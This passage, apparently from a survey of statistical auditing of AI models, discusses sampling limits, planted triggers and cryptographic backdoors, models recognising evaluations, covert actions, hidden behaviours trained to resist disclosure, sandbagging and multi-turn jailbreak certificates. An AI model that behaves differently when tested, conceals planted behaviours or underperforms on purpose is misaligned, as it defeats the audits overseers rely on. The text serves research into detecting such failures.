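These corrections don't help when the auditor finds no violations, because clean answers contain no information about how violations cluster. The safe approach is to count conversations instead of turns. A thousand clean conversations show that fewer than 0.3 percent of conversations contain a violation, whereas applying the rule of three to their 10,000 turns would wrongly give 0.03 percent per turn. The corrections are also unreliable when there are only a few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With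 Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

Agents, which carry out tasks by taking many actions in a row, have longer chains of dependence. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment*, point out that standard PAC bounds don't apply to steps because each step depends on earlier ones. They also blame the random choice of words, but this seems too broad. Two runs of the same task can turn out differently and still be independent draws if the auditor resets the agent's memory and environment between runs. The auditor can then apply the bounds to whole runs. Three hundred clean runs of 200 steps each show that fewer than 1 percent of runs contain a violation, and counting the 60,000 steps separately doesn't strengthen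 that guarantee.

Bensalem and colleagues suggest using martingale bounds when steps depend on each other. Hoeffding's proof still works if p is the average, across steps, of the chance of a violation given everything before that step. But this average covers only the situations that arose during the audit. An agent that behaved well for 10,000 steps of one long task may meet different situations in the next task.

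### The model class is too large

Active auditing and manipulation-proof estimates both rely on knowing that the model belongs to a limited class. For a large neural network, the known class is too rich to support either method. Lamb and colleagues note that bounds based on VC dimension are typically too loose to be informative for modern networks.

The rough formula VC/ε² shows how empty a guarantee covering every model in a chatbot's class would be. Suppose the class has a VC dimension of a trillion, one for each parameter. Estimating every model's violation rate to within one percentage point would then take about 10^16 answers. At 10 million answers a day, the chatbot would need 2.7 million years to produce them. Estimates for a single fixed model are unaffected because they don't depend on the class.

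Knowing how a model has changed could narrow the class of models an auditor must consider. Suppose the provider proves that its new chatbot is the certified one plus an 80-bit update, the size of the smallest update to Lamb and colleagues' judges. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 11,800 random prompts are enough to estimate the violation rates of all 2^80 possible chatbots to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The auditor could then reuse the same prompts to test the new chatbot, even if the provider had seen them. With an 800,000-bit update, the auditor would need about 110 million prompts. Queries alone can't establish that the update was so small.

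### The product keeps changing

All the guarantees so far apply to one fixed function. A chatbot's behaviour depends on its weights, temperature, filters, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions that the provider or a business customer places before the conversation), and the provider can change any of these at any time. If the chatbot searches the web, its answers can change even when the provider does nothing, for instance after someone posts an address online.

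Audits often test something other than the deployed product. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) tested 11 models with no system prompt or safety filters, in order to measure what each model had learned in training. A chatbot built on the same weights could have higher or lower rates.

If a provider changes the model halfway through an audit, the estimate describes an average of the two versions. If the leak rate rose from 0.02 to 0.18 percent, the audit would report 0.1 percent, although the current version leaks at 0.18 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, therefore calls for evaluations tied to a fixed version. Lamb and colleagues' certificates require the audited model's weights, sampling method, system prompt and distribution of prompts to stay the same. Bensalem and colleagues would re-estimate all probabilities from fresh runs after every model update.

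An auditor can cover variation that is already known. If a thousand businesses use the chatbot with their own system prompts, the auditor can draw a business at random for each query, in proportion to its traffic. This measures an average, so one business could still have a much higher rate. For agents, Messing treats the software around the model, which sets its instructions and tools, as another source of variation to sample. Neither method covers a configuration that doesn't exist yet. Tests for a changed model can detect a change after it happens, but someone has to decide in advance which changes end the certificate.

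### Which repairs are statistical

Random answers and dependent samples mainly require a better design and more data. The other four also need a decision about what the rule means, or access that queries don't provide.

| Assumption | Statistical repair | What else the audit needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | One answer to each random prompt, or repeats where prompts are scarce | Nothing, for an average rate |
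| Independent samples | Count whole conversations or runs | The ability to reset an agent between runs |
| Correct labels | Correct for the judge's errors, if violations are common enough | A decision on disputed answers, and many human labels if violations are rare |
| Known input distribution | Weight separate rates by kind of prompt | Users' traffic, or a decision on which prompts count |
| Fixed model | Sample known configurations and test again after changes | Notice of changes, and a decision on which ones end the certificate |
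| Limited capacity | None from queries alone | Proof that the model belongs to a small class |

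## Models that behave differently under audit and in use

An audit can mislead even if the provider and the auditor are both honest and the model never changes. This happens when the model breaks the rule only under a condition that is rare in the audit but common in use.

A model can behave differently under audit and in use without anyone intending it. Suppose the loan classifier wrongly refuses everyone paid in a foreign currency because it treats their income as zero. This affects only 1 in 10,000 test applications, but the lender then opens branches near a border, where a fifth of applicants are paid in the neighbouring country's currency. A chatbot whose address filter works only in English would fail in the same way if the auditor tested it in English and the provider then released it in Kenya. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint by Srivastava from February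 2026, gives the example of a self-driving car that encountered little snow in testing but whose owner drives in snow all winter.

If an auditor sends the classifier 1,000 random test applications, probably none will include foreign pay and none will be wrongly refused. The auditor then uses the rule of three to report a violation rate below 0.3 percent. That is correct for the test applications, but the rate at the new branches is 20 percent.

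### How large the error can be

Srivastava calls such a condition a trigger and derives how large the error in the auditor's estimate must be. In this section, ε is the probability of the trigger in the audit and δ is its probability in deployment. Earlier, ε and δ stood for the error margin and failure probability. The loss gap L is how much more often the model breaks the rule when the trigger is present. In the example, ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.2 and L = 1.

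The auditor is passive, which means that they draw m random inputs from the audit distribution and use the answers to estimate the violation rate in deployment. The model may be the flawed one or a safe one that gives the same answers except when the trigger is present. For at least one of the two, the average error of the estimate is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

With m = 1,000, this is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045, so the auditor's average error is at least 4.5 percentage points.

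The true minimum error is twice as large. With probability 0.905, the 1,000 applications contain no trigger, and the two models look identical to the auditor. One has a deployment rate of zero and the other of 20 percent, so whatever number the auditor reports, its errors for the two models add up to at least 20 points, an average of at least 10. The expected error, averaged over the two models, is at least 0.905 × 10, or about 9 points.

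The auditor needs 29,956 random test applications to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one trigger. If the applications came from the new branches instead, 14 would be enough.

### Choosing the queries

An auditor who suspects a problem with foreign pay can expose it with a single query. Srivastava therefore also gives a bound for adaptive auditors, who choose their own queries. In this case the trigger set is a random collection in which each possible input has probability ε of belonging. The auditor knows nothing about the collection, so m queries hit it with probability at most mε, however cleverly the auditor picks them. The average error is at least

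(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this bound is 0.0000225, about 2,000 times smaller than the passive bound, because the trigger is now rare in deployment too. If the deployment distribution is fixed first and the trigger set is random, users meet the trigger with probability ε on average, just as the auditor does.

Srivastava concludes that a large gap between ε and δ is a computational phenomenon, "not an information-theoretic one". On this view, a large gap arises only when someone in deployment holds a secret that the auditor cannot compute, such as a cryptographic key.

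The passive bound already allows δ to be far larger than ε without any cryptography if the trigger set is fixed before the users are. Suppose users then send triggers a fifth of the time. An auditor who knows neither the set nor the users still hits a trigger with probability at most 10 percent in 1,000 queries. By the same reasoning as before, the average error for one of the two models is at least 0.9 × 10, or 9 points. The gap does require that the auditor can't sample what users send, since otherwise about a fifth of its queries would contain a trigger.

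### Probing the model's internals

For an auditor who can see inside the model, Srivastava proposes a probe that detects whether the trigger condition is active. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. To estimate the deployment violation rate to within e, with failure probability η, the preprint claims that it is enough to have

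18 ln(12/η) / (γ²e²)

inputs from deployment and as many from the audit distribution. For a probe that is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of input, with e = η = 0.05, this comes to about 62,000 of each.

An auditor who has deployment inputs doesn't need the probe, because running the model on 738 of them and judging the answers gives the same accuracy, by Hoeffding's inequality.

The proof also contains an error. It corrects the violation rate among flagged inputs for the probe's mistakes but ignores how rare triggers are. In the loan example, nearly all the test applications that this probe flags are ordinary applications flagged by mistake. The formula would put the violation rate among applicants with foreign pay at about 0.1 percent, when it is really 100 percent. The white-box rate therefore still needs a valid proof.

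### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can find

Random trigger sets are a mathematical device, but a person can also plant a trigger on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get the decision it wants on any application by changing the application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank may be an honest provider that doesn't know its classifier has a backdoor.

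"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a firm can plant a backdoor in any classifier, so that anyone with a secret key can change the decision on an application by altering it slightly. An auditor who can query both the original and the backdoored classifier has practically no chance of finding an input on which they differ, unless the auditor has the key or an infeasible amount of computing time. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help the auditor produce another.

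The hidden-violation argument concerned one bad input among an enormous number. With a backdoor, every application has a bad input close to it, and the auditor still can't find any. So queries can't certify that a classifier from an untrusted trainer withstands small changes to its inputs. The witness sets described earlier avoid this limit only because the auditor knows that the classifier belongs to a simple class. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that, for some training methods, even the weights and training data don't reveal the backdoor.

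An estimate of the violation rate for ordinary applicants is still valid, since they almost never send a trigger by accident, but it becomes wrong once the firm starts selling its service.

The theorem proves that such backdoors are possible but doesn't show how many models have one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that poisoning, a common way of planting backdoors, can't achieve this kind of secrecy. The attacker adds training examples whose labels teach the model to react to the trigger. If training can teach the model the rule that defines the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together for a learnable rule, and both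 stayed at chance for a hard one.

This does little to help an auditor who can only query the model. Kaneko's defender has the model's weights and a supply of known triggers, whereas the auditor's whole problem is finding the first triggers.

### When the trigger is the audit itself

A model might also react to signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro calls models normatively indistinguishable if they follow different norms but produce the same evidence in a given evaluation. His theorem, described earlier, assumes that the audit is finite and that such a pair of models exists. It also assumes that a model's behaviour may depend on signals that accompany testing, but the proof doesn't need this, since two models can differ outside the audit without recognising anything. The theorem is therefore not evidence that real models recognise tests or change their behaviour in response. Santos-Grueiro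 does show that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such behaviour, by training a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signals an evaluation and to behave differently when that signal is missing.

A second result in the paper, more useful to an auditor, limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between audit and use. The behaviour depends only on the model's inputs, so it can't differ more than they do. Santos-Grueiro measures the difference in inputs by the mutual information I between the input and whether the model is being audited, and shows that the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in the two settings is at most √(2I).

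Suppose audits and real use are equally common, and the best possible guesser correctly identifies which one an input came from 75 percent of the time. The total variation distance between audit inputs and real inputs is then 0.5, so the model's violation rates in the two settings can differ by at most 50 percentage points. If no guesser can do better than a coin flip, the rates must be equal. An auditor can therefore limit the difference by making the audit look like ordinary use, but proving that no clue remains is as hard as proving that two distributions are the same.

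### How well models recognise tests

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study by Schoen and colleagues of models that act covertly. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that adding remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model took covert actions.

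The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, is to count how often a model writes that it is being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The UK AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published the results in 2026. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* gives the figures.

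| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Someone who only counted remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen. The second row has a weakness too, since it doesn't show how often the model would mistake real use for a test.

Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the Institute, measured both kinds of error. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each transcript came from. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

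A score of 0.89 implies a cut-off at which the model labels tests as tests at least 53 percentage points more often than it labels real use as a test. If the model complied whenever it applied that label and broke the rule otherwise, its violation rate would be at least 53 points higher in real use than under test. At a score of 0.76, the difference would be at least 31 points.

The models could produce these differences if they acted on their guesses. The study measures whether models can recognise a test, not whether they think about it or change their behaviour. The models also read whole transcripts and answered direct questions, which is easier than noticing a test in the middle of a task. They were partly recognising style, since the identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts explained about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings, when it should explain none.

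An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for evaluation awareness that never appears in the model's output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found it in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In one model family with published intermediate versions, it was present before any training as an assistant.

Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. Besides the result from Apollo Research and OpenAI, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 study in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. It cites another study in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open models. If awareness makes models safer, audits overstate compliance, but none of these studies provides a general correction that an auditor could apply.

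### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can test auditors by training a model to misbehave under some condition and asking the auditors to find out how it misbehaves. Auditors do well if the model is simple and the condition is common. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) hid one flaw in each of 24 models that use 25 clinical variables to predict stroke patients' outcomes. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs using only queries to the models. A program written for the task found all 24 flaws.

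The subgroup flaws affected 6 to 13 percent of patients. At 6 percent, a random sample of 49 patients has a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the subgroup. The auditor also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 percent failed the planned check, although most of those were real but small irregularities.

Language models are harder to audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained the models not to disclose them. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

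| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and openings forced on the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and messages the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, and continuations of raw text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model generated many varied prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the three techniques did no better than chat. They don't require the model's weights, but an auditor with only a chat window can't use them.

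Access to the model's internals helped less. On the easiest quarter of the models, five tools that use this access raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost 4 points, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out over all 56 models. This probably reflects the agent's weaknesses more than the value of the access, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use good tools, or followed misleading results and neglected better questions.

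With chat alone, the agent's success depended on how often the behaviour appeared. It reliably recognised models that flatter every user, but it rarely caught the models that give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally, because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. When a tool made these models write the user's messages, they wrote messages from users at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to identify the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

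Other experiments also suggest that auditors with only queries struggle when they don't know what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), none of five query techniques detected a model's planted loyalty until the auditors learned whom it favoured. Sheshadri and colleagues recount mixed results among human auditors. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), queries weren't enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests of ability. That study covered ten models and one team of auditors, and according to the paper, its results provide no quantitative guarantee.

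None of these success rates can be applied to a commercial chatbot. All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than behaviour that develops gradually over ordinary training. Commercial models may be easier to audit in another respect, because few have been trained specifically to deny a particular behaviour.

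## What has been certified about language models so far

A few teams have used random sampling to put confidence intervals on a language model's behaviour. This gives a guarantee, whereas a search that finds no hidden behaviour does not guarantee that there is none. Most of these certificates come from Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and their co-authors at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. This group bounds how often a model fails, because it expects every model to fail on some prompt. All but one of the certificates below use a two-sided exact binomial interval with 95 percent confidence. They differ mainly in where the prompts come from.

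### Bias between otherwise identical prompts

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, test a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. One prompt might ask the model to complete a sentence about a male programmer, and the other asks the same about a female programmer. The researchers put the same random prefix before both prompts, and an automatic detector decides whether the two answers show bias. They repeat this with 50 prefixes for each pair, drawn from one of three distributions:

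- random strings of tokens
- mixtures of jailbreaks (texts written to make a model ignore its safety training), which combine instructions from several jailbreaks and replace a few tokens at random
- a jailbreak with random noise added to the numbers that represent its words inside the model, which works only with open models

The prompts came from two public datasets and formed 250 pairs about gender and 48 about race. The table covers the gender pairs and gives the average bounds on the probability of an unbiased response for five of the nine models.

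| Model | Unbiased with no prefix | Certified range with jailbreak mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 92–100% |

Each certificate covers one pair of prompts and one distribution of prefixes. Mistral's low range therefore applies when such jailbreaks precede the prompts. With random strings as prefixes, its range on the same pairs was 92 to 100 percent. A model that gives 50 unbiased responses out of 50 gets a range of 93 to 100 percent, so Claude's result is close to the best this design can produce, though it still allows bias in up to about 8 percent of cases.

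The averages in the table are not confidence intervals for the average pair. Each model has 12,500 results (250 pairs with 50 prefixes each), enough by Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the average over all pairs to within 1.2 percentage points. The 250 separate certificates are less reliable as a set, because up to 5 percent of them, or about 12, can be expected to miss the true value.

The ranges also describe the detector's verdicts, which matched human judgments of bias in 76 percent of cases. A model that refuses to answer either prompt counts as unbiased, and Chaudhary and colleagues saw many such refusals from Claude and the Llama models.

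### Dangerous answers in a conversation

An attacker can split a dangerous request into several questions that look harmless. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, certify how often this works. Their main tests cover 68 dangerous requests, 40 about cybercrime and 28 about chemical weapons, biological weapons and other hazardous substances. For each request, they had language models write related but less harmful questions, kept 100, and linked those with similar meanings.

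A hundred questions can form about nine billion different conversations of five questions without repeats. The researchers sample them in four ways:

- random questions, each with a 20 percent chance of having a jailbreak in front of it
- a path from one linked question to the next
- a path that must end at a question close to the dangerous request
- an adaptive path, which tends to move towards the dangerous request after an answer and away from it after a refusal

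In the adaptive version, each question depends on the model's earlier replies. The certificate is still valid because each sample is a whole conversation, and the conversations are independent of each other. A conversation fails if GPT-4o judges that any reply reveals the dangerous information.

The researchers drew 50 conversations for each request and sampling method. The table shows the median bounds on the failure rate for paths that end close to the dangerous request.

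| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–11% | 20–47% |
| Nova Premier (Amazon) | 1–17% | 0.1–11% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5–24% | 31–60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20–46% | 43–72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23–51% | 54–81% |
| Mistral Large | 43–72% | 53–81% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest median range of all, 72 to 94 percent, for random cybercrime questions with jailbreaks.

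These certificates are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. A lower limit of 72 percent on the failure rate is a serious finding, but 50 conversations without a failure only show that the rate is below 7 percent. By the rule of three, showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure for each request.

Wang and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks underestimate the risk. For Mistral Large on cybercrime, the certified lower limit was more than 5 points above the failure rate on single questions in 151 of 160 certificates, and that far above the failure rate in fixed, scripted conversations in only 38. But the certificates use different conversations as well as a different statistical method, so the comparison mostly shows that some ways of asking are more effective than others, and a real attacker may find a better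 one than those tested.

### Driving scenes and private email addresses

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such certificates. The user describes the possible prompts as a network of items, and the program samples prompts independently from it and computes the interval. The same group has certified reading comprehension and how agents choose their tools, and Lumos can express many of these earlier designs in a few lines.

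One new certificate concerns models that answer questions about images, such as whether a right turn is possible in a simulated road scene. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL answered correctly 78 to 88 percent of the time in clear weather but 3 to 10 percent in heavy rain. The road was always clear in this test, so the model's mistake was to rule out a turn that was possible, though Chaudhary and colleagues call these wrong answers unsafe. They found a failure that seems more dangerous in another model, Llava, which answered that the road was clear when there was a barrier ahead.

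The stated sample size is 200 scenes per certificate, but 200 scenes cannot give the reported clear-weather accuracy of 83.2 percent. That accuracy would fit 208 correct answers out of 250, which also gives the published interval.

The other new certificate limits the probability that a model keeps an email address private when a random mixture of jailbreaks comes before a prompt from the Enron emails. A tool called Beaver calculates lower and upper limits for each prompt by accounting for all the model's possible answers, rather than sampling one. The researchers combine the limits for 50 prompts using an empirical Bernstein bound, which handles values between 0 and 1 as well as yes-or-no results. Averaged over ten certificates, the limits for Qwen3 4B were 52 and 76 percent, so the model leaks the address at least 24 percent of the time.

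When the researchers sampled one ordinary answer per prompt, the range was 94 to 99 percent. They explain that this sampling follows the model's default settings, while Beaver covers every answer the model could generate. The 24 percent figure therefore doesn't describe what users see at the default settings. A rule about leaks has to specify the settings, or the same model could pass one certification and fail the other.

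*CGRiC* (2026) bounds a different kind of risk, that of a structured answer. It splits the answer into separate claims, tracks which claims depend on which, and combines the risk limits for each claim into a single limit for the whole answer.

### Scores against published rules

None of these certificates covers whether a model follows its developer's own rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests this, but reports scores without a guarantee. It used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each of 46 statements from OpenAI's published rules, 49 from Anthropic's and 23 from Google's. Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts, and language models judged the answers.

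Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules in an average of 84 percent of cases, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's in 79 percent. Both models date from early 2025. When each developer's own model was the judge, the scores were 82 percent for Anthropic, 76 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Google.

Ahmed and colleagues chose the 980 Anthropic prompts so that GPT-4.1's scores from an earlier stage were spread evenly over a five-point scale, to get a mix of compliant and non-compliant answers. The prompts are therefore not a random sample, and the average score of 84 percent depends partly on how the researchers selected them. If the prompts were independent random draws, that score would give an interval of about 81.5 to 86 percent.

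The design does support a narrower claim. The models always chose the most likely next word, so the 84 percent figure is the judges' verdict on one fixed list of prompts, with no sampling error to estimate. The researchers kept all the generated prompts and their scores, so they could also weight each answer by how likely its prompt was to be selected. This would give a confidence interval for all the prompts that GPT-4.1 wrote, but not for the prompts that users write.

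Even with random prompts, 20 per statement would be too few to certify compliance with individual statements. If a model passed all 20 prompts for each of Anthropic's 49 statements, the auditor could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it violates each statement less than 29 percent of the time. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 686 compliant answers per statement, or about 33,600 in total.

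The judges sometimes applied the rules too literally. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm is to give a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency. Ahmed and colleagues think the problem is the rule's wording.

### Forecasting failures beyond the sample

A certificate based on a few thousand answers can't rule out rare failures that will still occur among billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a small sample. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives them information even about prompts that produce it only once in a million attempts.

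1. Draw m random prompts and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. A share 1/m of the prompts scores at least as high as the first, 2/m as high as the second, and so on. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the most dangerous of n prompts, set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert ψ back into a probability. (The published formula has the wrong sign in front of b.)

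Suppose an auditor measures how often each of 1,000 prompts makes the chatbot leak an address. The most dangerous prompt does so once in 10,000 answers, and the tenth most dangerous once in 100 million. So when prompts become ten times rarer, the number of zeros halves from eight to four. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts leaks once in 100 answers, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. An auditor who took only one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no leak.

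Jones and colleagues tested the method on up to 100,000 generated prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, p was the probability that the model would give one particular harmful sentence. Calculating this requires the model's next-word probabilities, which an auditor with only a chat window can't see. The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

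| Quantity forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most dangerous prompt | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of prompts above a dangerous level | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure in deployment | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

The forecast for the most dangerous prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. Increasing the test sample from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the typical error for 10,000 deployment prompts from a factor of about 140 to 19. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so these large factors correspond to average errors of less than 2 percentage points.

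In a smaller experiment, the researchers measured p by drawing 100 or 500 answers to each prompt and checking them for a keyword. The forecasts were right in 75 percent of cases about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

### The assumption that replaces the missing queries

The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, which extreme value theory gives some support for. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel, the line is approximately straight far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues give only an informal argument that language models fit this type, based on how their performance improves with training. The method also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie far enough into the tail.

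The hidden-violation argument still applies. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind that always makes the chatbot leak, such as a request in a rare language. A sample of 1,000 prompts misses this kind 90 percent of the time, and the fitted line then does not account for it. About ten of every 100,000 deployment prompts will be of this kind. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) finds that the forecast is usually too high, which is the safer error, but can be too low when the test prompts miss a rare kind that fails often. The paper proposes training models to make their failures easier to forecast, which only the developer can do.

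Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the sample size. Their forecasts have no confidence level, though they suggest adding uncertainty estimates in future work. A developer can therefore use the method to anticipate a likely failure, but not to certify that failures are rare. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes another extrapolation method, which estimates the probability of a rare behaviour from the model's internal word scores.

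The table compares the certificates with SpecEval's scores and the tail forecast. Every row assumes that the model and its settings stay the same.

| Property | Distribution of prompts | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased answers to a pair of prompts | Random prefixes before one fixed pair | 95% interval for each pair, at best 93–100% unbiased | The detector is right, and users write such prefixes |
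| No dangerous answer in a conversation | Random sequences of questions related to one dangerous request | 95% interval for each request, at best 0–7% failures | The judge is right, and attackers ask in similar ways |
| Correct answers about road scenes | Simulated scenes for one task in one kind of weather | 95% interval, 7 to 15 points wide | The simulated scenes resemble real roads |
| Keeping an email address private | Jailbreak mixtures before one fixed prompt | 95% interval for the average probability | The rule covers all possible answers, beyond those at default settings |
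| Following published rules (SpecEval) | Generated prompts selected by score | None beyond the listed prompts | The judges read the rules correctly |
| Worst prompt in a deployment (tail forecast) | Same distribution as the test prompts | None, only a forecast | The line stays straight, and the sample misses no dangerous kind of prompt |
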